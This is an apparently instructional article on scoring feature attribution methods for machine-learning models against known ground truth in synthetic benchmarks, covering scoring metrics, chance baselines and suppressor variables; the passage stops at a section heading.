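# Scoring feature attributions against known ground truth in synthetic tasks

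## What a feature attribution is, and how its correct answer can be known

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per part of a model's input, that describes how much each part mattered to the output. The parts, or features, may be the columns of a table, the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the time points of a recording. People compute attributions because many models, especially deep neural networks, are too large for anyone to find the reason for a prediction by inspecting the model directly. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings of the features.

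Real data can rarely settle such a disagreement. Researchers therefore build artificial tasks in which they know the importance of each feature in advance, because they wrote either the rule that generates the data or the model itself. They then score attributions against that ground truth.

### Local and global scores

A model that multiplies its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, returns 1 for the input (1, 1). An attribution of (½, ½) shares that output equally between the two inputs. An attribution of (1, 1) is also defensible, because setting either input to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0.

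Both are local attributions, meaning that they describe a single prediction. A global attribution describes the model as a whole. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a network that predicts whether patients in critical care will die. A global method gives age one score, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient. Averaging local scores over many inputs produces a global score, but positive and negative scores can cancel out. Other methods produce global scores directly. SAGE, for example, gives each feature a share of the model's predictive performance over a whole dataset.

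### The main methods

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. In the product model at (1, 1), it is 1 for both inputs. The gradient is nearly zero wherever the output has levelled off, even for a feature that brought the output to that level, which is a known weakness. Input times gradient multiplies each rate by the feature's value. In the product model this again gives (1, 1), which sums to twice the output. The scores sum to the output only for linear models.

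Integrated gradients compares the input with a second input, called the baseline. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature's value. For the product model, each feature's gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), so the average is ½ and the attribution is (½, ½). The attributions always sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.

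Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a neutral value and records how far the output falls. With zero as the neutral value, occlusion gives (1, 1) for the product model, counting the shared effect twice. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids the double count. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output from adding each one. In the product model, adding the first feature leaves the output unchanged and adding the second raises it by 1, so each feature gets ½. The number of feature subsets doubles with every extra feature, so exact calculation is generally impractical beyond about 20 features. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values by sampling or, for decision trees, compute them exactly from the structure of the tree.

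LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM need access to a neural network's internals. LRP starts from the output and passes it backwards layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, so that the total stays constant. Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. It weights each feature map from the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heatmap, which the user enlarges to the size of the image.

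Synthetic image benchmarks test integrated gradients and Grad-CAM most often. Each method appears in 11 of the 16 benchmarks reviewed in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026).

### The baseline

Integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP all need a baseline value to represent an absent feature, and the choice of baseline changes the result. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product model. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), only the second input changes on the way to (1, 1), and integrated gradients returns (0, 1) instead of (½, ½). Both answers are correct, because each divides up the difference between f(1, 1) and the output at its own baseline.

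Common baselines are all zeros, the average of the dataset, a random sample of real examples and, for images, a blurred copy. Each has a drawback. In an image, zero usually means black. Integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so a black pixel then scores exactly zero even if the model recognises the object by its black colour. The average image of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, is a uniform grey.

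Replacing features can also produce an off-distribution input, one unlike any in training. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal in the training data, the model was never trained on (1, 0), and its output there is an extrapolation. When attributions are scored, the ground truth often depends on a particular baseline, so a method that uses a different baseline can lose points for making a different comparison.

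### Why real data have no answer key

Marking the bird's pixels as the correct answer for a photograph of a bird is unreliable, because the model may classify partly by the background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on Grad-CAM-type heatmaps, explains that a heatmap that leaves the background out would then misdescribe the model.

Asking experts to mark the relevant features does not show which attribution is correct, because they mark what a person would use. Agreement with their marks measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits human expectations. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model computes, and an attribution can have one without the other. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou et al., 2021) describes a cancer model whose attributions other researchers had compared with scientific knowledge.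 A model can predict cancer well from signals that are not in the textbooks, so a mismatch would not have shown that the attributions were wrong.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes the same problem with judging heatmaps by eye. An odd-looking heatmap may come from a faulty method applied to a sound model, or from a sound method applied to a faulty model. A convincing one may come from a faulty method that happens to hide a model's faults. Of the four combinations of method and model, only a sound method applied to a sound model leads the viewer to the right conclusion.

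### The recipe, and two kinds of ground truth

Nearly all synthetic benchmarks follow the same steps, though their materials differ a great deal. One example is a task from *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining models* (Cortez and Embrechts, 2013).

1. Build data with known relevant features. The task uses three numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is positive when 0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) exceeds 0.6. By design x₁ matters most and x₃ least.
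2. Obtain a model, by training one on the data or by writing one by hand. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trained a small neural network on this task. It reached an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, of 0.98.
3. Compute attributions for a set of test inputs.
4. Score how closely they agree with the ground truth, using one of the metrics that the next section defines.

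The weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 are a global answer. The sine curve is steep near 0 and flat near 1, so a small change in x₁ changes the output much more at some points than at others. Checking a local attribution therefore requires a separate answer for each point.

"Relevant" can also be defined in two ways. Data-based ground truth defines a feature's importance by how it relates to the target in the process that generated the data, while model-based ground truth defines it by whether the feature changes the output of the model being explained. If a badly trained network never learns to use x₃, it can still label most points correctly, because x₃ adds at most 0.125 to the sum. In that case, x₃ has some importance under the data-based definition but none under the model-based one. An attribution method that reports zero for x₃ would describe the network correctly, but a benchmark that uses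 data-based ground truth would give it a lower score.

Zhou and colleagues checked an earlier benchmark whose designers had specified whether the foreground or the background of an image was relevant. A single model trained on those images reached high accuracy on the foreground alone, on the background alone and on both together, so the designers' specification did not determine what a model would use.

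Researchers disagree about which ground truth is correct. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti want an explanation to describe the model even when it relies on spurious correlations. Haufe and colleagues argue that explaining the model function alone is not enough for purposes such as correcting data or scientific discovery.

### Three places to fix the truth

Most benchmark designers define the correct answer through the data. They write the labelling rule, train an ordinary model and treat the features in the rule as correct. In 12 of the 16 image benchmarks in the review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the correct answer is the object or region that decides the label. The approach works with any trainable model, but it assumes that a model that predicts accurately must be using the intended features. DFKI, the German research centre behind the VXAI review, states this assumption on the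 review's companion website.

That assumption is safer in some designs than in others. The dataset in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background carries no information about the class, so a model that classifies well has little else to use but the shape. It may not use every pixel of the shape, though, since a corner may be enough to tell a square from a circle. When either of two cues is enough to identify the class, high accuracy doesn't show which one the model uses.

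Building the ground truth into the model's weights removes this doubt. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of small test cases, pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models, citing the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models can fit the same data equally well. If the designer sets the weights, there is only one model to consider, and its behaviour can be worked out from those weights. However, attribution methods may behave differently on the less orderly weights that training produces. The form of the model also limits which methods can be tested. Riccardo Guidotti's synthetic classifiers of 2021 consist of rules, with no layers or gradients, so they can test methods that work only from inputs and outputs, but not LRP or Grad-CAM.

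A third group of designers trains a model first and then measures each feature's true importance by changing the input. Hesse and colleagues did this in 2023 with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds. They remove one part, such as the beak, and take the resulting fall in the model's output as the importance of that part. Their training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not an off-distribution input. The method also works when the model is inaccurate. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti extended it to time series and could still compute the effect of each removal on the output of a classifier with an F1 score of only 0.63.

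However, an intervention is itself a kind of attribution, and it can miss features that matter. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing only one doesn't change the output, so measuring single removals gives each feature zero importance, even though together they determine the output. Zhou and colleagues raise a closely related objection to evaluations that remove features one after another.

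The choice of intervention can also favour a particular method. In their test on the three-number task above, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti define the importance of a feature as the change in output when its value drops by one hundredth, which is almost the definition of a gradient. The gradient method reached a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, against 0.64 for integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 0.56 for LIME. Much of that gap probably comes from the match between the gradient method and this definition of importance.

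### From test functions to reviews

Cortez and Embrechts published the earliest work in DFKI's list of synthetic ground-truth datasets. They tested measures of input importance by fitting neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and decision trees to ten synthetic datasets, five for regression and five for classification. Later datasets used images. In 2017 Ross and colleagues added grey patches to the corners of images in a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of the patches revealed the label during training but was random at test time. In 2019 Yang and Kim pasted objects into photographs of scenes so they could train one model to name the object and another to name the scene.

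Progress was uneven, and researchers often worked in isolation. As late as 2020, Amiri, Weber and colleagues wrote in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods* that research on explanations, unlike other fields, did not typically use ground-truth data. They proposed writing explanations as equations, generated three datasets this way and used them to evaluate LIME.

In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues went through 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full and kept 362 that proposed a metric for explanations or a variant of one. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 references, compares explanations with a ground-truth dataset. In DFKI's listing, only 50 of these references use synthetic data. The other 69 rely on human annotation and so mostly test plausibility.

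The image review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues followed in February 2026. Most of the 16 proposals it covered had not analysed earlier work of the same kind, and they differed on which attribution method was best. In the later comparison by Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, which tested nine methods on three kinds of data, no single method was best either. On the similarity measure, the plain gradient came first on tables, and RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks, came first on time series. On images, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients tied for first at 0.38, with the plain gradient just behind.

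## How agreement with the known answer is scored

An alignment score measures how closely an attribution agrees with the ground truth. Researchers use more than a dozen formulas for it, and two formulas can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders. In the example below, an image has ten pixels in a row, of which the first three are relevant. Methods A and B each divide a total attribution of 1 among the ten pixels.

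| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Method A | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Method B | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Method A gives one of the three relevant pixels a very high score but ranks the other two near the bottom. Method B ranks all three near the top but scores them only slightly higher than the other pixels.

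The row of yes/no labels, called a ground-truth mask, marks which features count as relevant. In the formulas below, aᵢ is the attribution of feature i, G is the set of relevant features, K is the number of features in G, and N is the total number of features.

### The peak and the total

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel. It comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), a paper on heatmaps for photographs. If the highest-scoring pixel lies in G, the image counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss:

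pointing game = hits / (hits + misses)

A scores 1 and B scores 0, because B's highest attribution, 0.16, is on pixel 4. Pixel 1 has an attribution of 0.15, but only the pixel with the highest attribution affects the result.

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant features:

mass accuracy = (sum of aᵢ over G) / (sum of aᵢ over all features)

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced this measure for its benchmark of rendered scenes. Other researchers call it the energy-based pointing game. A scores 0.47 and B scores 0.42, and pixel 1 alone supplies 0.40 of A's total. A heatmap with all its weight on one relevant pixel would score a perfect 1. Arras and colleagues accepted this because their masks cover whole objects, and a network may need only part of an object. They want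 most of the weight to fall inside the mask, but it doesn't have to cover the whole mask.

*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) gives a formula that connects mass accuracy to the pointing game by raising every attribution to a power α before computing the share inside G. At α = 1, the result is mass accuracy. As α grows, the largest attribution outweighs the others and the result approaches the pointing game's score of 1 or 0.

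### The order of the features

Relevance rank accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, takes the K highest-scoring features and gives the fraction that are relevant:

rank accuracy = (number of the top K features that lie in G) / K

Here K is 3. A's top three are pixels 1, 4 and 5, so it scores 1/3. B's are pixels 4, 1 and 2, so it scores 2/3.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the whole ranking. As a threshold is lowered through the scores, the curve plots the share of relevant features above it against the share of irrelevant ones. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature outranks a randomly chosen irrelevant one. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant pixel. In A, pixel 1 outranks all seven irrelevant pixels, while pixels 2 and 3 outrank only pixel 10, so the score is 9/21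 = 0.43. In B, each relevant pixel outranks every irrelevant pixel except pixel 4, so the score is 18/21 = 0.86.

AUC-PR is the area under a similar curve that plots precision against recall. Precision is the share of features above the threshold that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant features that are above the threshold. A common way to compute AUC-PR is to average the precision at each relevant feature in the ranking. A's relevant pixels are at positions 1, 8 and 9, so the precisions are 1, 2/8 and 3/9, and their average is 0.53. B's are at positions 2, 3 and 4, which gives precisions of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 and an average of 0.64.

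AUROC and AUC-PR differ most when the relevant region is small. For example, in an image of 10,000 pixels with 10 relevant ones, an attribution might rank 100 irrelevant pixels first and the 10 relevant pixels next. Its AUROC is 0.99, because the relevant pixels still outrank nearly all the others, but its AUC-PR is only 0.05. AUC-PR describes this heatmap better, because a person looking at the brightest 100 pixels would see nothing relevant.

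These three scores depend only on the order of the attributions, not their size. Squaring every value in A or B would leave the scores unchanged.

### Overlap and distance

Intersection over union, or IoU, compares two sets of pixels. The evaluator first keeps the highest-scoring pixels, which form a set S, and then computes

IoU = (number of pixels in both S and G) / (number of pixels in S or G)

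If S contains the top three pixels, A scores 1/5 and B scores 2/4. If S contains only the top pixel, A scores 1/3 and B scores 0, so the choice of threshold determines which method scores higher. A high IoU requires the kept pixels to cover the whole region and stay inside it. An attribution that marks only the corner of a square will therefore score badly, even if the network used only the corner.

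Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, a benchmark of networks with hand-set weights, avoid the threshold. With gᵢ equal to 1 for relevant features and 0 for the rest, they define

soft precision = Σ|aᵢgᵢ| / Σ|aᵢ|

soft recall = Σ|aᵢgᵢ| / Σ|gᵢ|

and F1 as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For non-negative scores, soft precision is the same as mass accuracy. Soft recall adds what mass accuracy leaves out, which is whether every relevant feature received a high score. After scaling each map so that its largest value is 1, A has a recall of 0.39 and B has 0.88. The F1 scores are 0.43 and 0.57.

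Unlike the scores so far, the Hausdorff distance distinguishes a near miss from a distant one. It is the largest distance from any kept pixel to its nearest relevant pixel, or from any relevant pixel to its nearest kept pixel, whichever is greater. A lower score is better. With the top three pixels kept, A scores 2, because pixel 5 is two steps from pixel 3, and B scores 1. A single stray pixel at the far end of the row would raise either score to 7.

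Karagoz and colleagues also define a version without a threshold. For each relevant pixel, it sums the distances to all pixels, weighting each distance by the other pixel's attribution, and then averages these sums over the relevant pixels. This reverses the order of A and B, which score 2.59 and 2.65. Oddly, though, a map with all its weight on pixel 2, in the middle of the region, scores better (0.67) than a map that matches the mask exactly, with equal weight on the three relevant pixels (0.89).

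### Graded answers

A mask divides features into relevant and irrelevant. Some benchmarks provide more detailed ground truth, such as the coefficient of every variable in a linear model, so evaluators can check the order, sign or size of the attributions.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings. If dᵢ is the difference between a feature's two ranks, and no ranks are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

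Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

*OpenXAI* (2022), a toolkit for testing attributions on tables, uses rank correlation and five other measures, all taken from the same work by Krishna and colleagues on disagreement between methods. Four of the five use only the K most important features, with K now chosen by the evaluator. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top K features that the attribution and the ground truth share. Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same position in both lists. Sign agreement requires the same sign instead, and signed rank agreement requires both. The fifth measure, pairwise rank agreement, is the fraction of all feature pairs that have the same order in the attribution and the ground truth.

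*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) illustrates the ranking with the attribution (0.1, −0.9, 0.3, −0.2). Features are ranked by absolute value, so the order is second, third, fourth, first. Suppose the correct coefficients are (0.5, 0.8, 0.4, −0.1), which give the order second, first, third, fourth. With K = 3, the two lists share the second and third features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only the second feature has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3. Of the two shared features, only the third has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is also 1/3. No shared feature matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. Across all four features, four of the six pairs are in the right order, and the rank correlation is 0.4. The same attribution can thus score anywhere from 0 to 2/3, depending on the measure.

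Other measures treat attribution and ground truth as two distributions, each scaled to sum to 1. Similarity, or SIM, is the amount they share:

SIM = Σ min(aᵢ, gᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the attribution approximates the ground truth, and lower is better:

KL = Σ gᵢ log(gᵢ / aᵢ)

If the three relevant pixels in the example each have a true importance of 1/3, A's SIM is 0.40 and B's is 0.42. The part of A's 0.40 attribution to one pixel that exceeds 1/3 adds nothing to its SIM. The KL divergences are 1.45 for A and 0.87 for B. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used SIM and KL for their benchmark of removable parts, whose ground truth is graded. The gradient method's similarity of 0.98 on their three-number task is a SIM score. They took both measures from research on predicting where people look in a picture, a field that has long compared heatmaps.

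*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes how eight measures used to evaluate saliency models behave. Its ground truth is human eye movements, but the same mathematics applies to attributions. KL is extremely sensitive to zeros. If A gave pixel 3 a score of exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant. With the constant used in the paper, A's divergence would jump from 1.45 to about 12, and nearly all of that would come from the constant. This matters for attributions because some methods, including Grad-CAM, set large parts of an image to exactly zero. SIM doesn't have this problem, but a prediction centred on the right spot reaches the maximum SIM only if its blur matches that of the ground truth.

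### What uninformative scores earn

Whether a score of 0.4 is good depends on what an uninformative attribution would score. For the ten pixels, the table gives the average score of random attributions, except in the last three rows. There the average depends on how the random values are distributed, so those rows instead use a flat map that gives every pixel the same value.

| Measure | Method A | Method B | No information |
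|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| IoU, top three pixels | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| AUC-PR | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Hausdorff distance, top three (lower is better) | 2 | 1 | 5.25 |
| Soft F1, largest value set to 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| SIM | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 1.45 | 0.87 | 1.20 |

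Method A has the better peak and total, but its IoU is no higher than chance, and its AUROC, soft F1 and KL are worse than those of an uninformative attribution.

The chance level for the pointing game, mass accuracy and rank accuracy is K/N, the fraction of the image that is relevant. AUROC has a chance level of 0.5 regardless of the region's size, which makes it easier to compare across datasets. AUC-PR's chance level approaches K/N in a long list but is higher in a short one like this. Spearman's correlation averages 0 for random scores.

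Measures of plain error can mislead in another way. The Python package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), which generates time series with known relevant windows, includes the mean absolute error between attribution and mask among its measures. An attribution of zero everywhere has an error of K/N, so it looks nearly perfect when the relevant window is short. On the ten pixels, this all-zero attribution has an error of 0.30, slightly better than A's 0.31 and B's 0.32.

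*OpenXAI* reports results for random attributions alongside those of real methods. On HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features, the ground truth is the coefficients of a logistic regression. Random attributions scored 0.149 on feature agreement, 0.046 on rank agreement, 0.076 on sign agreement, 0.024 on signed rank agreement, 0.50 on pairwise rank agreement and 0.002 on rank correlation. Most of these scores follow from simple counting. A random feature is in the correct position about one time in 23, or 0.043, and also requiring the correct sign halves any score.

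Feature agreement is the exception. *OpenXAI* describes the reported value as an area over all possible values of K, but a random attribution shares K/23 of its top K features with the truth on average, which would give an area of about one half. The published value for random attributions, 0.149, is close to the average for K from 1 to 6, so the calculation probably stopped at small values of K. New results are comparable with these figures only if they use the same range. The random row is still useful because it shows that SHAP and input times gradient, which both scored 0.029 on rank agreement here, did worse than chance.

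A baseline that ignores the model can be harder to beat than random scores. In the original pointing game, always pointing at the centre of the image was right 69.5% of the time on VOC07, a set of photographs with labelled objects, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. LRP, applied to one of the networks in that test, reached 68.1%. On COCO, whose photographs are more crowded, the centre was right only 27.7% of the time. The pointing game paper therefore also reports results on a difficult subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. On this subset, the centre was right 42.6% of the time for VOC07 and 19.4% for COCO. Designers of synthetic images can avoid the problem by placing the relevant object at random.

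### Choices made before scoring

Many attributions contain negative values, for features that lower the output, but most formulas above are meant for non-negative values. If attributions sum to 0.6 inside the mask and −0.5 outside it, mass accuracy is 0.6/0.1, or 6. Evaluators therefore either take absolute values, which treats a strong negative as important, or set negatives to zero, which discards them. If the ground truth also has signs, they can instead score positive and negative attributions separately. In the main task of Zhang and colleagues, a network names the most common colour in an image, and pixels of rival colours count against the answer. They score positive attributions against the pixels that raise the output and negative attributions against those that lower it. They also compare absolute values with both groups of pixels together, but a method that got every sign wrong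 could still get a perfect score on this combined measure.

In colour images, each pixel has separate attributions for red, green and blue, which the evaluator has to combine. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them and reported, for each method and measure, the one that gave the highest score. Sums of squares worked best for mass accuracy. In the ten-pixel example, squaring every attribution raises A's mass accuracy from 0.47 to 0.76 and B's from 0.42 to 0.49, which may explain this result, although squaring adds no information about which pixels matter. Tuning each method this way shows the best it can do, but a user with real data has no known answer to tune against and may do worse.

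Scaling can also change which map scores higher. Mass accuracy and the ranking measures do not change if every value doubles, but soft IoU does. It replaces the two counts in IoU with sums, dividing the sum of the smaller of aᵢ and gᵢ at each pixel by the sum of the larger. If each map sums to 1, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.12. If each map has a maximum of 1, A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.40. Dividing by the maximum sets A's one large value to 1 and leaves its other values small, so a single extreme pixel can spoil the score of an otherwise good map.

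The score depends on the shape of the mask, and the same object can be masked in several ways. An attribution that exactly fills a disc has an IoU of 1 against a mask of the disc, but 0.79 against the box that encloses it, because the corners of the box are background. If the disc has a radius of 20 pixels and the mask is a line two pixels wide just inside its edge, the IoU is about 0.19. None of these masks is wrong, but if a network recognises circles by their edge, the outline best describes what it uses.

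Enlarging a mask generally raises the scores that depend on K/N. The pointing game on photographs allowed a 15-pixel margin around each object because some of the heatmaps were only 7 pixels across on their shorter side before enlargement. A mass accuracy of 0.40 is eight times the chance level if the region covers 5% of the image, but below chance if it covers half. One simple correction is (score − chance) / (1 − chance), which gives 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect score. Baer's package can also adjust AUROC and AUC-PR for the size of the relevant window. Cheng and colleagues showed in work on image segmentation that IoU is also biased towards large objects, because their interiors contain so many pixels that errors along the edge hardly affect the score.

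Finally, evaluators decide which inputs to include. When tuning the methods, Arras and colleagues used only questions the network had answered correctly. They also discarded cases in which Grad-CAM returned a map of zeros, for which mass accuracy would be zero divided by zero. Both decisions are reasonable, but discarding the empty maps leaves one way Grad-CAM fails out of the scores.

### How much the choices change the result

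Karagoz and colleagues tested several of these choices together. They used four datasets:

- 1,400 synthetic images of circles, squares and triangles
- 1,400 synthetic 3D volumes containing spheres, cubes and pyramids
- BRISC2025, with 6,000 slices from brain scans
- MosMedData, with 1,110 chest CT scans, of which 50 test scans had annotations to score against.

The study trained a small convolutional network on each synthetic dataset and adapted larger pretrained networks to the medical datasets. The masks mark where the object or the disease is. The study does not establish that the networks used exactly those pixels, so the ground truth is data-based for every dataset, and for the scans it depends on human annotation.

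Before scoring, the heatmaps of 15 attribution methods were profiled by two properties, keeping only the top 10% of pixels in each map. The boundary mass ratio is the share of the retained attribution that lies on the edge of the retained area. Local entropy measures how evenly attribution is spread within each patch of the map, averaged over all patches. Empty patches count as zero, so scattered dots get a higher value than a compact blob. Grad-CAM and its relatives consistently produced compact regions, while integrated gradients produced edge-like or scattered maps, depending on the dataset.

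They then scored four contrasting methods: Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, the plain gradient and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's heatmap by a more detailed gradient-based map. They derived four masks from each object: the full region, its boundary, its bounding box and a small central point. They used one measure from each of five families: IoU, the pointing game, mass accuracy, the Hausdorff distance and the share of attribution outside the mask. The last is 1 minus mass accuracy, so they left it out of the rankings. They computed every measure once on the continuous map and once on a thresholded version keeping the top 10% of pixels.

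To combine measures with different units, Karagoz and colleagues standardised each score and averaged the results. They then ranked the four masks for each method. Because the scores are relative to those of the other methods, a method's top mask is the one under which it compares best with them. They used Kendall's tau to measure how much this ranking changed between continuous and thresholded scoring. Tau is the number of pairs of masks in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

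| Dataset | Kendall's tau | Methods whose top mask changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2D synthetic images | 0.67 | 1 of 4 |
| 3D synthetic images | 0.42 | 2 of 4 |
| Brain scans | 0.42 | 1 of 4 |
| Chest CT | −0.17 | 3 of 4 |

On chest CT, the mask that suits a method under one version of the measures is a poor guide to which mask suits it under the other. The −0.17 is an average of four very different values. The ranking for Guided Grad-CAM reversed completely, giving −1, while the ranking for the plain gradient changed by a single swap, giving 0.67. With only four masks to rank, one swap of neighbours is enough to lower tau by a third. The CT results also come from only 50 scans. When the researchers resampled their test data 1,000 times, the leading masks under continuous scoring were mostly stable on the other datasets, but less so on CT. For integrated gradients, the region mask stayed in the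 top two in only 65% of the CT resamples.

Kendall's tau here compares masks, not attribution methods, but the study's detailed results show that the order of the methods can also change. Under the region mask, thresholding changed the top method on the brain scans from Guided Grad-CAM to Grad-CAM. On the 3D synthetic images, integrated gradients fell from first to third and Grad-CAM moved to first. The top method stayed the same on the 2D images and on chest CT, so low agreement about masks does not always mean a different top method.

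Karagoz and colleagues also varied the threshold from keeping the top 1% of pixels to keeping all of them. The pointing game was the most stable measure, because the highest-scoring pixel is kept at every threshold. IoU and mass accuracy were moderately sensitive, and the Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive. Scores varied less on synthetic data than on real scans, and less with point masks than with region or boundary masks. Some of these differences may arise because the researchers measured sensitivity by the spread of the scores. A distance in pixels can vary far more than a fraction between 0 and 1, and overlap with a tiny point mask is always close to zero, so it has little room to vary.

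Karagoz and colleagues looked for a range of thresholds over which each score settles near its final value. Apart from the pointing game, hardly any combination of method, mask and measure settled before the top 15% of pixels, and many settled only at 75% or 90%. Thresholds that high are of little use because they approach keeping every pixel, at which point every method has the same IoU, equal to the relevant share of the image. The usual threshold, the top 10%, lies where scores are still changing, so a result there should be reported with results at several other thresholds. They recommend reporting this sensitivity and using both continuous and thresholded measures.

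They also recommend matching the measure to the type of heatmap, for instance using overlap with region masks for methods that produce compact regions. That could help someone studying a single method, but in a comparison each method would get the test that suits it best, and the scores would no longer measure the same thing.

Karagoz and colleagues define an alignment score as the spatial match between a heatmap and one chosen mask under one stated measure. They caution that a high score does not establish that the explanation is faithful to the model, that the model's prediction is correct, or that the explanation is useful to anyone. They call for separate tests of the model and tests with people to settle those questions.

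## Linear data with a feature that helps the model but says nothing about the target

A blood marker may rise with a disease but also have a different normal level in men and women. If the disease is equally common in both sexes, knowing a patient's sex does not by itself help diagnose it. But a model given both the marker reading and the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex, which makes its diagnoses more accurate. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives this example. Sex is here a suppressor variable, meaning a feature that is statistically independent of the target but improves prediction by letting the model remove noise from another feature. Data-based and model-based ground truth differ for such a feature even for the best possible model.

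Two features are enough to build a suppressor. Let s be the signal that the model should recover and d a distractor, meaning noise unrelated to the signal:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

y = s

A model given only x₂ can do no better than guess. A model given both features can recover the target exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s. The best linear model therefore has weights (1, −1), which are equal in magnitude. If s and d both have mean 0 and variance 1, the best linear prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, with a mean squared error of ½. Adding x₂ reduces the error to zero.

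### What attribution methods give the suppressor

Suppose s = 1 and d = 2 for one input. Then x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2, and the model outputs 1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Occlusion with zero | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, interventional | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, observational | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

The two versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in a missing feature. Interventional SHAP draws the missing value without regard to the known features. For a linear model, each feature then gets its weight times its difference from its average, which is 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. Observational SHAP draws values that are typical given the known features. If only x₁ = 3 is known, the best estimate of d is 1.5, so the expected output is also 1.5. Adding x₂ lowers this to the true output of 1, a change of −0.5. If only x₂ is known, the expected output stays at its average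 of 0, so x₂ contributes nothing when it is added first. Averaging over the two orders gives x₂ an attribution of −0.25.

Stefan Haufe and other neuroimaging researchers introduced the activation pattern in 2014. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. Here x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, so the pattern is

(2·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0)

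Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one feature and the model's output. The output equals s, which is independent of x₂, so the entry for x₂ is zero. Unlike the SHAP values, the pattern is a global attribution.

### A benchmark with 64 pixels

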